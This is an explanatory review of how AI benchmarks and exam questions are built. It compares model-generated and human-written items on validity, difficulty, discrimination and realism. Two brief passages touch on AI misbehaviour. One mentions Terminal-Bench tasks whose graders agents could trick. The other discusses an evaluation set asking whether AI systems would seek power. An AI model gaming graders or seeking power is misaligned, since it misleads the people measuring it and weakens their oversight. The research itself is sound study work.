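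Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a task is probably broken if a leading model always fails it. For Terminal-Bench 3, this rule would have been wrong more often than right, since most of the 125 tasks have a reference solution that works. Anthropic recommends the rule as a warning sign for simple tasks, where it probably works better than for candidate tasks that contributors designed to defeat current models. The result also suggests that pipelines such as *Endless Terminals*, which discard every task that a strong model fails, may lose many sound ones.

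The 78 tasks in the last row may not all be sound. For 53 of them, the records show only one run of the reference solution, and a solution that passes once may fail the next time. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues therefore call these tasks "certified-unsolved candidates" and do not claim that they are truly hard.

The study cannot provide a general error rate for expert-written tasks either, because it screened only the tasks that nobody had passed, where faults are likely to be most common. The information about who contributed the tasks is also incomplete, and many of the 639 tasks were candidates that reviewers later rejected.

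Of the 1,081 proposals, 555 were closed without being accepted. The most common reason was that the task was too easy, but many others had ambiguous instructions, unreliable environments or graders that agents could trick. Agents passed the ambiguous tasks 17% of the time on average and the broken or unreliable ones 18%. Many sound but difficult tasks have similar pass rates, so a filter that looks only for low scores would have let these faults through. Tasks with graders that could be tricked had an average pass rate of 41%, which would not have looked suspicious. A language model assigned the reasons for rejection after a single reading of the reviewers' discussions, so the figures for each reason are approximate.

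### People repeat themselves too

Task sets written by people also contain families of similar tasks. The clearest cause is templates, as in WorkBench. Xu and colleagues name several other agent benchmarks whose builders collected templates and filled in the blanks. Unlike the repetition in a generator's output, this repetition is deliberate, because templates yield many tasks for little extra work. But they reduce variety, and a fault in one template can spoil a whole family, as the line breaks did in WorkBench's ten email tasks.

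People also write tasks about what they know. Xu and colleagues note that some research teams found tasks by reviewing records of their own computer use. Such tasks are realistic, but they reflect the habits of computer science academics, and the method doesn't show how important the tasks are or how much time other people spend on them. Xu and colleagues tried to avoid this bias by starting from O\*NET. This worked better for choosing occupations than for choosing tasks, because most of the tasks' content still came from what the researchers knew of such workplaces. *A Matter of TASTE* reports a related limit in customer-service benchmarks, where hand-written scenarios use few of the possible combinations of tools.

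Examples may narrow people's ideas, as they can a model's. GAIA's annotators received questions written by the researchers as a guide, much as GPT-3 received seed tasks in Self-Instruct. To encourage variety, Mialon and colleagues did not give the annotators a fixed list of sources. They did not measure how varied the resulting questions were, and they acknowledge that all are in standard English and many depend on English-language web pages. Having many contributors does not fully solve the problem either, since Terminal-Bench 3's reviewers turned down some proposals for duplication.

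These cases show that tasks written by people aren't always varied, but not that they are as repetitive as those written by models. A person who writes fifty tasks remembers the earlier ones, whereas a model doesn't retain them between separate calls, and a second person brings different experience. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, the human-made benchmarks also had a wider vocabulary than the generated ones.

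## What happens when people and models write the same kind of test?

When a model writes questions to the same specification as a human-written test, readers often find them just as good, but several comparisons have found them easier for other models or for students. Results are more mixed on how well the generated questions separate strong test-takers from weak ones. In a large study of American college classes, they did this about as well as published examination questions, but in a 2026 dental examination they did it clearly worse than questions from the faculty. Much of the variation seems to come from how researchers produced and selected both the generated and the human-written questions.

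### GPT-4 Turbo writes two reading tests again

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model when they began, write new questions for two existing reading comprehension tests under the original guidelines. Both tests use passages from Wikipedia. CondaQA tests whether a model understands what follows from a negated statement. For example, one passage explains that adult manatees lack premolars, and the question is whether a skull with premolars could have come from an adult manatee. DROP requires counting, comparing or calculating with details in the passage, such as the scores in a report of an American football game. Crowdworkers wrote the original questions under detailed instructions, so the study compares the model with careful human writers rather than specialists.

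GPT-4 Turbo did badly with the instructions meant for crowdworkers. Only three or four of 16 CondaQA questions were valid, depending on the version of the instructions, and ten of 16 DROP questions were valid. Valid questions follow the guidelines, under which a CondaQA question must be about an implication of the negated statement and a DROP question must require reasoning over the passage.

Gill and colleagues therefore wrote new prompts by trial and error, and one of them read 16 outputs after each major change. It helped to have the model write eight questions for each passage and keep the first that passed a series of checks, each a separate call to a model. Other improvements did not carry over from one dataset to another. Adding examples of different types of reasoning raised the number of valid DROP questions from 7 to 12 out of 16, but lowered the number of valid CondaQA questions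 from 13 to 6.

In larger samples, 72.8% of 114 CondaQA questions and 88.7% of 115 DROP questions were valid, down from 81% and 100% with the final prompts on the small samples. Such a drop is likely when someone chooses a prompt for its results on a few examples.

Both tests also include edited versions, in which a small change to the passage or the question can change the answer. These help identify models that get the original right by a shortcut. When GPT-4 Turbo only had to undo the negation, 98% of its edits were valid, compared with 65% when it had to add a step of reasoning to a DROP question.

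### Readers like the new questions, and models find them easier

Sixteen researchers and doctoral students in language processing then compared generated questions with original ones, without knowing which were which, and chose the one that better met the guidelines. For CondaQA, they preferred the generated question in 11 of 31 pairs and the original in 10. For DROP, they preferred the generated question in 8 of 32 pairs and the original in 6. The remaining pairs were ties. Generated edits did better in some categories, but when the edit had to add a reasoning step, the reviewers preferred the original in 11 pairs and the generated one in 6.

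The preference is clear, at 8 to 3 and 7 to 1, only for pairs where both the annotator and one of the researchers judged the generated question valid. That selection favours the model, because it removes faulty generated questions but keeps faulty originals. Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated questions did well because they are simpler and follow the guidelines more literally, whereas crowdworkers interpreted them in their own ways and added flourishes.

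To compare difficulty, the researchers took the generated questions that one of them had judged valid. They had three people answer each question and kept only those on which at least two agreed. This left 59 CondaQA questions and 66 DROP questions. Five models answered these and a sample of the original questions. In the table, the CondaQA scores are percentages of correct answers, and the DROP scores measure overlap with the reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

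| Model | CondaQA, original | CondaQA, generated | DROP, original | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions, although the difference for Llama on CondaQA was negligible. Llama did worse on the generated CondaQA questions under a stricter measure, which requires a correct answer for all four versions of the passage. It met this standard for 51.2% of the original questions but only 36.4% of the generated ones. Gill and colleagues treat Llama as the one exception to their finding, but the gap nearly disappeared when they asked about each version in a separate conversation (27.9% for the original questions and 27.3% for the generated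 ones).

The higher scores cannot be mainly due to models answering their own questions, because GPT-4 Turbo gained only three points on the CondaQA questions it wrote, less than GPT-4o, o3-mini or Qwen did.

The large gap on DROP is partly due to the sample. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on the original questions in the comparison but 83.1 on 1,000 ordinary DROP questions, close to its 84.8 on the generated ones. GPT-4 Turbo's questions may therefore be barely easier than the average DROP question. The comparison used only originals for which people had also written an edit with an extra reasoning step, and these were unusually hard, for reasons Gill and colleagues could not fully explain. DROP's creators had also rejected any question that an early reading model could answer, while the generated questions faced no such filter. For CondaQA, models' scores on the sample are close to their scores on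 the full test, so the average gap of about seven points there is better evidence of a difference in difficulty.

The order of the models also changed on CondaQA, where GPT-4o moved from last place to first, but not on DROP. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests cannot yet replace human-written ones even for ranking models. However, chance could account for much of the change in order on CondaQA, because with only 59 questions each model's score has a standard error of about five points, and the five scores on the generated version lie within eight points of one another.

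One pair of DROP questions, about a football game between Detroit and St. Louis, suggests how a valid question can be too easy. A crowdworker asked how many yards longer the last touchdown was than the first, so the reader has to find both touchdowns among many other scores and subtract. GPT-4 Turbo asked how many touchdowns Kevin Smith scored, which the reader can answer without counting because the passage describes his last one as "his second of the game". In CondaQA, the human-written questions are also longer, averaging 27 words compared with 18 for the model-written ones.

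The checks may have contributed to this. Gill and colleagues point out that their prompts split question writing into small steps that a model could verify, which made more questions valid but may also have made them easier to answer. They did not test that possibility. Prompting for harder questions would mean repeatedly reviewing questions and collecting human answers until the difficulty was right.

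### Questions about a model's own inclinations

Some tests have no correct answers, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain why two versions give different results. In 2022 Anthropic published about 24,500 multiple-choice questions about how an AI would behave, such as whether it would take an opportunity to gain influence. People wrote roughly a third of the questions, and language models, mainly an early internal version of Claude, wrote the rest. Crowdworkers checked samples.

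If both kinds of question measure the same inclination, a model should answer them similarly. Researchers who tested this in 2024 found an average difference of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku across the 16 categories. The largest difference was for power-seeking, where Haiku chose the power-seeking answer for 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

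That extreme case may come from an error in the answer key. The researchers found that the answers to the model-written questions about power were labelled the wrong way round. If they calculated Haiku's 88% before correcting the labels, the true figure is 12% and the gap is 13 points rather than 63. The other categories still differed, most of them by a statistically significant amount.

A simple classifier using the questions' embeddings correctly identified whether a person or a model wrote each question 99% of the time, although the researchers found this hard to do when they read a random sample. Layout could have helped the classifier, because the human-written questions had a uniform format and the generated ones did not. A language model asked to describe the differences also mentioned formality, realism and choice of topic.

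Many of the generated questions had obvious faults. Some answer options came with hints, including one marked "PICK THIS". Other entries lacked a question or contained stray formatting codes, and some questions appeared more than ten times. But the researchers also found faults in the human-written questions when they read them, and a model that graded all the questions for quality from 1 to 10 gave the human-written ones an average of 7.2 and the generated ones 8.1.

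They then built a better generator with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It wrote 40 questions in each call, with a line of reasoning before each one, and a randomly chosen instruction varied the setting or style. Another model discarded every question that scored below 7. These changes reduced the average difference in responses to two or three points and the classifier's accuracy to 70%, but only when the prompt also included topics taken from the human-written questions. Much of the original disagreement therefore seems to come from the questions' topics. The researchers left those topics out of their final version to avoid copying the human writers' limited choice of subjects. On two measures based on embeddings, the final version was about as varied as Anthropic's generated questions.

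### Difficulty and discrimination in college exams

Examiners judge a question by its difficulty and its discrimination, which they estimate from students' answers. Difficulty is how hard the question is for those students, and discrimination is how well it separates stronger students from weaker ones. A question that everyone gets right or everyone gets wrong has no discrimination.

The simplest measures use percentages. Difficulty is the share of students who answer correctly, so a higher number confusingly means an easier question. Discrimination is the share of correct answers among the top 27% of students minus the share among the bottom 27%. Larger studies often use item response theory, which estimates students' abilities and the properties of the questions together. In a common version, the probability that a student of ability θ answers correctly is

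P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β))),

where β is the difficulty and α the discrimination. A student whose ability equals β has an even chance. The higher α is, the more sharply the chance rises as ability increases past that point.

Isley, Gilbert and colleagues used this model in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, one of the largest tests of generated questions with real students. In spring 2025, 1,208 students in 71 American college classes took ten-question exams written by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Another 478 students in 20 statistics classes took questions from a practice exam for Advanced Placement Statistics, a standardised test that American high-school students take for college credit. Neither students nor instructors knew where the questions came from.

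For each class, o3-mini received the syllabus, past homework or exams, and five Advanced Placement questions as examples. It wrote questions one at a time and judged each, and it received some of the accepted and rejected questions before writing the next. After accepting 20, it rechecked the answers and kept the ten it rated hardest. No one edited the questions.

The generated questions were still easier. Measured in standard deviations from the average student's ability, their average difficulty was −0.45, compared with 0.35 for the Advanced Placement questions. Their average discrimination was 1.3, compared with 1.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With these averages, the formula gives an average student a 64% chance of correctly answering a typical generated question and a 40% chance for a typical Advanced Placement question. In the classes, 60% of answers to the generated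 questions and 39% of answers to the Advanced Placement questions were correct.

The comparison is weakened because the subject of the class decided which exam students took. All the Advanced Placement questions went to statistics classes, while the generated ones covered other subjects such as programming and chemistry. A pre-test that everyone took puts the students on a common scale but cannot remove differences between the subjects. Students had also probably learned more of what the generated exams tested, because those exams were written for each course, whereas the Advanced Placement questions came from a pool of 24 that o3-mini matched to the courses as closely as the pool allowed. Random assignment would remove the differences between groups of students. *AI vs Human Exam Assessment and Development (AHEAD Trial)* (2026) is designed to randomly assign first-year medical students at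 the University of British Columbia to one of two 112-question mock exams with the same learning objectives.

### Generated questions in the same booklets as real ones

In *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues gave the same pupils questions written by people and questions written by a model. In autumn 2024, 1,201 fourth-graders in southern Poland worked through booklets drawn from 96 real questions from TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science in schools, and 96 that GPT-4o had written in Polish.

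The researchers wanted to see what the model could do with little human help, so they edited the questions only to correct spelling and other small errors. They also removed near-duplicates and questions with no correct option, repeated options or false statements. But a third of the set were questions that subject experts had rated highly in an earlier round, so the questions the pupils saw were better than the model's raw output.

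In that earlier round, experts had found the generated questions only slightly weaker than the real ones. They considered 63% of the mathematics questions from the best prompt ready to use, compared with 66% of those from TIMSS. But they also found some serious faults. One question asks which process is essential for a plant's survival, and photosynthesis, respiration, transpiration and pollination are all defensible answers. Others use words such as "ecosystem" that Polish pupils learn several years later.

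Pupils' answers showed that a considerable number of the generated questions had difficulties outside the range of −2 to 2, which covers most pupils and almost all the TIMSS questions. Many of the generated multiple-choice mathematics questions were too easy, and many of the science questions with written answers were too hard. One of the science questions received no correct answers.

Average discrimination was similar for human-written and model-generated questions, but only the generated set included questions with negative discrimination, meaning that stronger pupils were less likely than weaker ones to answer them correctly. Such questions usually have a wrong answer key or a misleading option.

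Asking for harder questions did not solve the problem. A prompt that told GPT-4o to make mathematics questions "a bit challenging" produced more difficult questions than the other prompts did, but also more very easy ones.

Despite these faults, the two sets measured nearly the same abilities. When Muszyński and colleagues estimated each pupil's ability separately from the generated and the TIMSS questions, the estimates correlated at 0.88 in mathematics and 0.90 in science. So a set can contain a fair number of poor questions and still rank pupils much as an established test would. The TIMSS questions also had an advantage that has little to do with who wrote them, because they had already been through years of trials in which the study's organisers could drop weak ones.

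### Medical and dental exams

Two studies from 2026 tested generated questions against those of a single university department and reached different results. Hölzing, Meynhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology*, used a regular examination taken by 157 medical students in Würzburg. Senior staff had written 15 of its questions, and a GPT model fine-tuned on the department's lecture slides, publications and past exam questions had written the other 15. (The paper calls the model GPT-4 in its summary and GPT-3.5 Turbo in its methods.)

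Students answered 81% of the staff's questions correctly on average and 79% of the generated ones. The discrimination indices, calculated from the top and bottom 27% of students, were 0.09 for the staff's questions and 0.08 for the generated ones. Anything below 0.20 counts as poor. Most questions were too easy to separate stronger students from weaker ones well, and the two kinds were about equally bad at it.

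Before calculating these averages, Hölzing and colleagues removed one staff question with an index of −0.22, because weaker students had done better on it than stronger ones. They kept three generated questions with slightly negative values. With the removed question included, the staff's average would be about 0.07. The study found no difference, but it could easily have missed one, because with so few questions the margin of error on the difference is also about 0.07, nearly as large as the averages themselves.

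Damor, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested a much newer model and found a clear difference. Two experienced teachers of endodontics, the branch of dentistry that includes root-canal treatment, wrote 30 questions. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote another 30 in July 2026, three in each of ten conversations on different topics. The researchers used all of these unedited. One hundred dental interns then answered all 60 questions.

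In the median case, 84% of the interns answered a generated question correctly, compared with about 72% for a teacher's question. The generated questions' discrimination index was 0.16 lower on average (margin of error 0.04 to 0.27). Eleven of the 30 generated questions had an index below 0.20, compared with two of the teachers' questions.

The wrong answer options seem to be the main reason. A wrong option that fewer than 5% of students choose is almost useless, because so few students fall for it. All three wrong options were this weak in five of Claude's questions and in none of the teachers'. Teachers know which mistakes their students make and can build them into the options. Claude had only the name and definition of each topic and general rules for writing plausible options.

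Two outside experts checked all 60 questions and found no clinical errors. Ten reviewers also tried to identify whether a person or a model had written each question, and were right only about 29% of the time. Reviewers who saw no difference should be right about half the time, so this score suggests that they did see a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps because they expected the more polished questions to come from a person. Damor and colleagues instead interpret the score as a sign that the model imitates a professional's style well.

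### Game-theory problems from GPT-5 and from professors

Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, studied recognition in more detail, using problems for undergraduate game theory courses. They collected problem sets and exams from instructors at five American universities and had GPT-5 write problems with two prompts. The short prompt resembled what a busy professor might type. The long one included advice on style and a warning that an expert would try to detect the model's work. Gemini 3 Pro then rewrote every problem in a uniform voice, so that evaluators could not rely on style, and wrote all the solutions.

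Sixty-seven students who had taken game theory, about half of them doctoral students in economics, each judged whether 40 problems were written by people or models, earning 50 cents for every correct answer. Their average accuracy was 50.9%, no better than guessing. Doctoral students did no better than undergraduates. The students attributed 55% of GPT-5's problems to people.

Golub and colleagues also pooled all 2,680 judgements, which were 50.9% accurate. They calculated that accuracy this high would occur only 1.4% of the time if the two kinds of problem did not differ, and concluded that the evaluators could detect a difference as a group. This probably overstates the evidence. The researchers estimated chance accuracy by shuffling the problems' labels many times, which gave an average of 48.8% instead of 50%. The average seems to be low because evaluators tended to answer "human" and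 the pool contained more GPT-5 problems than human ones, although each evaluator saw about equal numbers of both. An accuracy of 50.9% is unremarkable compared with 50%. None of the three groups of evaluators, who saw different prompts or saw no solutions, did significantly better than chance on its own.

The evidence is somewhat better for evaluators who saw solutions. When at least moderately confident, they were right 53.4% of the time, with similar results for both prompts. Evaluators who saw only the problems were right exactly half the time, even when confident.

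A statistical classifier provides stronger evidence that the problems differ. Using nine simple features, such as the number of words and equations, it identified the source of new problems in 70% of cases for the long prompt and 67% for the short one. The most consistent clue was the length of the solution relative to the problem. Human-written problems averaged 149 words and their solutions 293, while the problems GPT-5 wrote from the long prompt averaged 188 words and their solutions 299. Golub and colleagues interpret the instructors' shorter set-ups, with solutions of about the same length, as more reasoning per word of set-up. In CondaQA, however, the human-written questions were longer than the generated ones, so shorter wording is not a general sign of human writing. Because no students took the problems as a test, the study does not show which kind is harder or teaches more.

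### A question can be easy for a model and useful for a class

The results for students and for models are easier to reconcile once we recognize that a question's difficulty depends on which people or models answer it. In item response theory, a question provides α²P(1 − P) of information about a test-taker of ability θ, where P is that test-taker's chance of answering correctly and α is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The information is greatest when P is 50% and close to zero when the test-taker is almost certain to be right or almost certain to be wrong.

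A typical question in Isley and colleagues' generated exams has a discrimination of 1.3 and a difficulty of −0.45. It provides 0.39 units of information about an average student, but only 0.02 about a student three standard deviations above the average, who has a 99% chance of answering correctly. Language models do not really belong on a scale made for students, but a benchmark similarly provides little information when every model passes. An exam with an average score of 60% can be very informative about a class but would not help rank leading models, because they would all get nearly full marks.

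A model's ability to write a good exam for first-year students is weak evidence that it can write a good benchmark for newer models. The students know less than the model writing the questions, but a benchmark needs questions that some of the best models fail because they lack the ability being tested. The reference answers to those questions are the hardest to check.

The student examinations also disagree with one another, and they differ in too many ways to isolate a cause:

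| Study | Generator and its material | Human selection or editing | Human-written questions | Discrimination of the generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isley and colleagues | o3-mini, with course materials and sample exam questions | None | Published practice exam | About equal |
| Muszyński and colleagues | GPT-4o, with up to five TIMSS questions as examples | Removal of obvious faults; experts chose a third | Questions kept after international trials | Similar on average, some negative |
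| Hölzing and colleagues | GPT model fine-tuned on slides and past exams | Review by an education specialist | Senior staff, reviewed the same way | Equal, both poor |
| Damor and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5, with topic names and definitions | None; experts checked accuracy | Two experienced teachers | Clearly lower |

A newer model did not guarantee better questions. In *Large Language Models in Medical Education*, 25 questions that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote for a neurophysiology test in summer 2023 were about as difficult as a teacher's but distinguished less well between strong and weak students. Damor and colleagues found something similar three years later with Claude Sonnet 5. These results suggest that a stronger model can still write wrong options that no student chooses, but the two tests differ in subject and students, so they do not show that generators have failed to improve.

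Source material may matter more. The two generators that matched their human counterparts most closely worked from past exams or homework from the course, which show what the students have learned and what level the teacher expects. The two versions of the safety questions also agreed much better after the generator received the topics of the human-written ones. But a generator that works from past exams may also reproduce their weaknesses, as could have happened in Würzburg.

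Human selection probably helps generated questions match the difficulty of human-written ones. In *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions compared with human-authored items*, examiners at the University of Cologne's medical school compared 24 pairs of questions on the same topics in summer 2025. They chose from candidates that GPT-4o wrote for each topic, and asked for new ones in two cases where neither candidate was suitable. Students answered 67% of the selected questions correctly, compared with 65% of the human-written ones. It is less clear that selection improves discrimination, which is hard to judge before students have answered the questions. In the Polish study, the science questions that experts had chosen still included more with low discrimination than the TIMSS questions did. The dental experts approved every question that later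 failed to separate the interns.

The outcome also depends on how good the human questions are. In anaesthesiology, the generated questions matched those of the senior staff with an index of 0.08, whereas 19 of the dental teachers' 30 questions scored 0.40 or above. Claude's questions did worse than the dental teachers', but ten of them still reached 0.40, which no question in the Würzburg examination did, human or generated.

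## Do generated and expert-written tasks resemble what people ask for in practice?

Generated and expert-written tasks only partly resemble real requests. Requests generated from a sample of tools often combine unrelated needs, hint at which tools to use, and include details that a user would leave out. Expert-written tasks avoid some of these faults, but they also tend to be fuller and tidier than real requests, and they cluster in fields where answers are easy to check. Researchers have compared the phrasing of tasks with logs of real use, at least in programming, but they have compared the mix of tasks mainly with employment statistics. Claims that someone would make a given request rest mostly on the judgement of the benchmark's builders and raters.

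### Need, phrasing and mix

Realism has three parts. The need is realistic if someone would plausibly make the request. The phrasing is realistic if a user would word the request that way, including what they would leave out. The mix is realistic if the benchmark contains different kinds of request in roughly the same proportions as in actual use.

A benchmark's tasks can reflect real needs, be worded naturally or represent the range of what people ask for without doing all three. "Cancel my next meeting with Carlos" expresses a common need in ordinary words. "Call the deletion function on the earliest future event that lists Carlos as a participant" expresses the same need in words no office worker would use. ToolBench's request for cat facts, basketball news and a hotel in Houston could be worded naturally and still be something nobody wants. A thousand natural requests to cancel meetings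 would be a poor sample of what people ask an office assistant to do.

A realistic task isn't necessarily a valid one, since genuine requests can be too vague to grade. Contrived requests can still be solvable and have correct reference solutions.

### Requests that give away their tools

Many of the unrelated needs in ToolBench requests arise because the tools were sampled before the requests were written. An automatic checker judged about a fifth of the training requests incoherent. But even a coherent request can reveal its own solution. *GTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from several generated sets. In one from ToolBench, the user asks for a mathematical equation drawn in typed characters and then a piece of text drawn the same way, which matches the supplied functions almost one for one. In another, from a set called m&m's, a user who needs an illustration for a children's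 book also asks for all the objects in it to be identified and labelled. These steps follow the order of the supplied tools, which are an image generator, an object detector and a tagger.

When a user lists the steps in a request, a model can fulfil it without much planning. In the GTA benchmark, by contrast, one user supplies images of a table and a sample chart and asks for the table as a chart of the same type. The model has to work out that it needs to describe the sample chart, read the text in the table and then draw a plot.

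GTA has 229 tasks and 14 working tools. Experts wrote the first examples, and annotators then invented new scenarios for the same tools or a slightly different selection. The instructions could not obviously refer to a tool. Three annotators carried out every task by hand, recorded the tool calls, and dropped tasks on which a tool gave a wrong result. On questions with text answers, GPT-4 was correct 47% of the time and GPT-4o 42%, while the other 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored below 25%. These scores do not measure how much harder the indirect phrasing made the tasks, because GTA also requires models to work with images.

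Annotators wrote these queries for the benchmark, starting from a set of tools as ToolBench's generator did, although Wang and colleagues call them "real user queries". Some of the rules made the tasks less like real requests. The rule against obvious references to tools excludes "please describe the image for me", which people do ask. Answers to search questions had to stay the same over time, so the guidance recommends asking for the mapo tofu recipe on the BBC Good Food website instead of a recipe for mapo tofu. That makes grading easier, but most people who want a recipe don't care which website it comes from.

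### Tools made to fit existing conversations

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reversed the order in *MTU-Bench*, starting with what users had said and inventing tools to match. They took conversations about tasks such as booking flights and restaurants from public datasets. Many of these datasets have labels for what the user wants and the details the user gives, and a program turned the first into a function and the second into its arguments. For example, a request to "find a flight from charlotte to las vegas" became a call to a flight function with two cities. Where the labels were missing, GPT-4 created the function.

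This produced many functions that did the same thing under different names, and merging them cut the number by a factor of about 20, to 136. GPT-4 then wrote the calls and made up their results. The set has 54,798 dialogues, 431 of them for testing. Three experts checked each test item, and a fourth settled disagreements.

With this order, the choice of tools cannot force unrelated needs into one request, but the tools are never implemented, so no call runs. The users are also less real than the description "real-world user instructions" suggests. In MultiWOZ, one of the main sources, crowdworkers played the customer and followed goals that researchers had given them. MTU-Bench therefore provides good evidence that people would phrase requests this way, but weaker evidence that they would make these requests unprompted. Its mix of topics also depends on which datasets were available.

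Researchers can also check a need by asking people whether it seems plausible. *AppSelectBench* (2025) tests whether models choose the right application for a job, and human judges gave its generated tasks an average of 4.6 out of 5 for realism. The judges had to consider both the plausibility of the task and whether the wording was artificial, so the score does not separate need from phrasing. It is also hard to interpret without a score for real requests to compare it with. And since judges rate tasks one at a time, they would not notice that a set contains far too many of one kind.

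### What models ask about a page

Models also write different kinds of questions than people do. In *Can LLMs Ask Good Questions?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had four models each write four questions about each of the same 256 Wikipedia passages. GPT-4o sorted these into ten types, along with human-written questions from TriviaQA, which trivia enthusiasts compiled, and HotpotQA, whose questions crowdworkers wrote to require facts from several paragraphs.

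| What the question asks for | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | The four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person or the source of something | 34.2% | 39.7% | 9.3–14.8% |
| A specific fact or figure | 10.5% | 9.5% | 18.3–30.5% |
| A description or explanation | 3.0% | 1.5% | 27.1–44.7% |
| The outcome of an event | 0.2% | 0.8% | 9.6–14.1% |

The reference answers in the human-written sets average about two words. The answers to the generated questions averaged 7 to 14 words, even after Zhang and colleagues shortened them as far as they could without lowering their quality rating. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the types of question generated.

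The four models clearly tend to generate questions that call for explanations, but the study does not show that these questions are less realistic than the human-written ones. Both human-written sets are tests, and test writers prefer questions with one short answer because these are easy to mark. Someone reading about a rare coin may well want to know not only how many exist but also why it matters, which was one of the generated questions. A comparison with questions that readers had typed into a search engine would be more informative.

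The way people work also affects what they ask. In HotpotQA, the human-written questions focus on the beginning of the passage, while the models' questions cover it more evenly. *Bringing legal knowledge to the public by constructing a legal question bank* (2025) found a similar habit among people who wrote questions about 100 pages of legal information. A single paragraph was enough to answer 90% of their questions, compared with 83% of the machine-generated ones. The paper's explanation is that the workers read one paragraph, wrote questions about it and moved on. A tenant with a legal problem doesn't know which paragraph holds the answer, so the generated questions may be more realistic in this respect.

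### What users leave out

Logs of real use provide a better standard than either generated or expert-written tasks. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied logs at the Chinese technology company Tencent. They found that users combine several simple wishes in one message, rely on things said earlier in the conversation, and switch between giving tasks, asking follow-up questions and chatting. Existing benchmarks seldom require a model to recover details from earlier messages. By the researchers' count, 15.7% of tasks in one version of a widely used function-calling benchmark require this, and none in ToolBench do, because each ToolBench task is a single message.

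Many ToolBench requests leave out details, usually ones the agent cannot find, whereas real users more often leave out details that the other party can work out.

Yu and colleagues then built 256 dialogues with four tasks each. Models wrote the drafts using samples from the logs as examples, and people checked the tasks and the correct calls. None of the 57 models they tested completed all four tasks in more than 15% of dialogues. This figure is low largely because all four tasks had to be right. The best model completed 61% of individual tasks, and at that rate it would get four in a row right about 14% of the time. A more informative result is that its accuracy fell from 78% on the first task in a dialogue to 50% on the fourth, as more of the necessary information lay in earlier messages.

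The user habits come from logs, but the benchmark does not reproduce how often they occur in practice. Users withhold information in every dialogue, and the four kinds of task appear in roughly equal numbers. The benchmark can therefore test whether models cope with such users, but its scores do not predict how often models would fail in ordinary use. The same caution applies to *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 models with simulated users who are ambiguous, uncooperative or change their minds, and found that no model succeeded more than 40% of the time.

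### Coding benchmarks against 718 real prompts

The most direct comparison with logs is about programming, and its benchmark texts were written by people. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) took the first message of each session in SWE-chat, a public collection of more than 6,000 sessions between developers and coding agents. They removed small talk, pasted model output and anything else that was not a programming request, which left 718 prompts. They compared these with 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks built from bug reports and feature requests on GitHub, a site where developers share code.

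GPT-5.4 labelled each text's style and the kinds of information it contained. In 88% of the real prompts, the user stated only the problem or the wanted feature, sometimes with a minor extra such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark statements were that sparse. The rest also included details such as the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the bug, or a description of the user's system. The tone was casual in 87% of the real prompts and formal in 94% of the benchmark statements.

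Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 of the benchmark tasks to match the real prompts, without changing the code or the correct fix. All seven models they tested did worse, by 6.4 percentage points on average. The drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for new features. One model rose from fourth place to second.

They then changed one aspect of the prompts at a time for four of the models. Casual wording had no significant effect when all the information was kept. Removing minor extras, system details and reproduction steps from bug reports lowered scores by 1.8 points in total, and removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered them by another 8.0 points. For feature requests, leaving out the reason for wanting the feature lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, though the drop was significant for only one model. Only about 5% of real prompts included either the desired behaviour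 or the reason.

A benchmark's requests can be worded very differently from users' requests and still produce similar scores, as long as they contain the information users would provide. Kim and colleagues conclude that ordinary leaderboard scores overstate how well models perform in real use. That is probably right for a single attempt, but part of the drop may come from the grading. The tests stay the same when the request no longer states the desired behaviour, so a model can make a sensible change and fail because the tests check for a different one. A real user could correct it in the next message. The study also left out the strongest coding models, which may be better at guessing what a user wants.

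The results do not show that generated tasks are less realistic than expert-written ones. People with real problems wrote the GitHub reports, but they wrote them for other developers, who would have to reproduce the bug and perhaps discuss it for weeks, rather than for an agent that already had the code open.

### Which requests make it into a benchmark

A set of tasks can have an unrealistic mix even if each task is realistic. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a tool that searches benchmarks for examples of a given use. The share of retrieved examples that were relevant varied widely between variants of the same request. It was 97% for formatting a response in Markdown, but only 41% for formatting one as a bulleted list.

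In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined the kinds of work covered by 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks, sampling from the larger benchmarks. GPT-5 matched each task to categories of work in O\*NET, the occupational database that TheAgentCompany's builders also used, and two annotators largely agreed with its choices on 90 tasks. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although most tasks in both fields are done on a computer.

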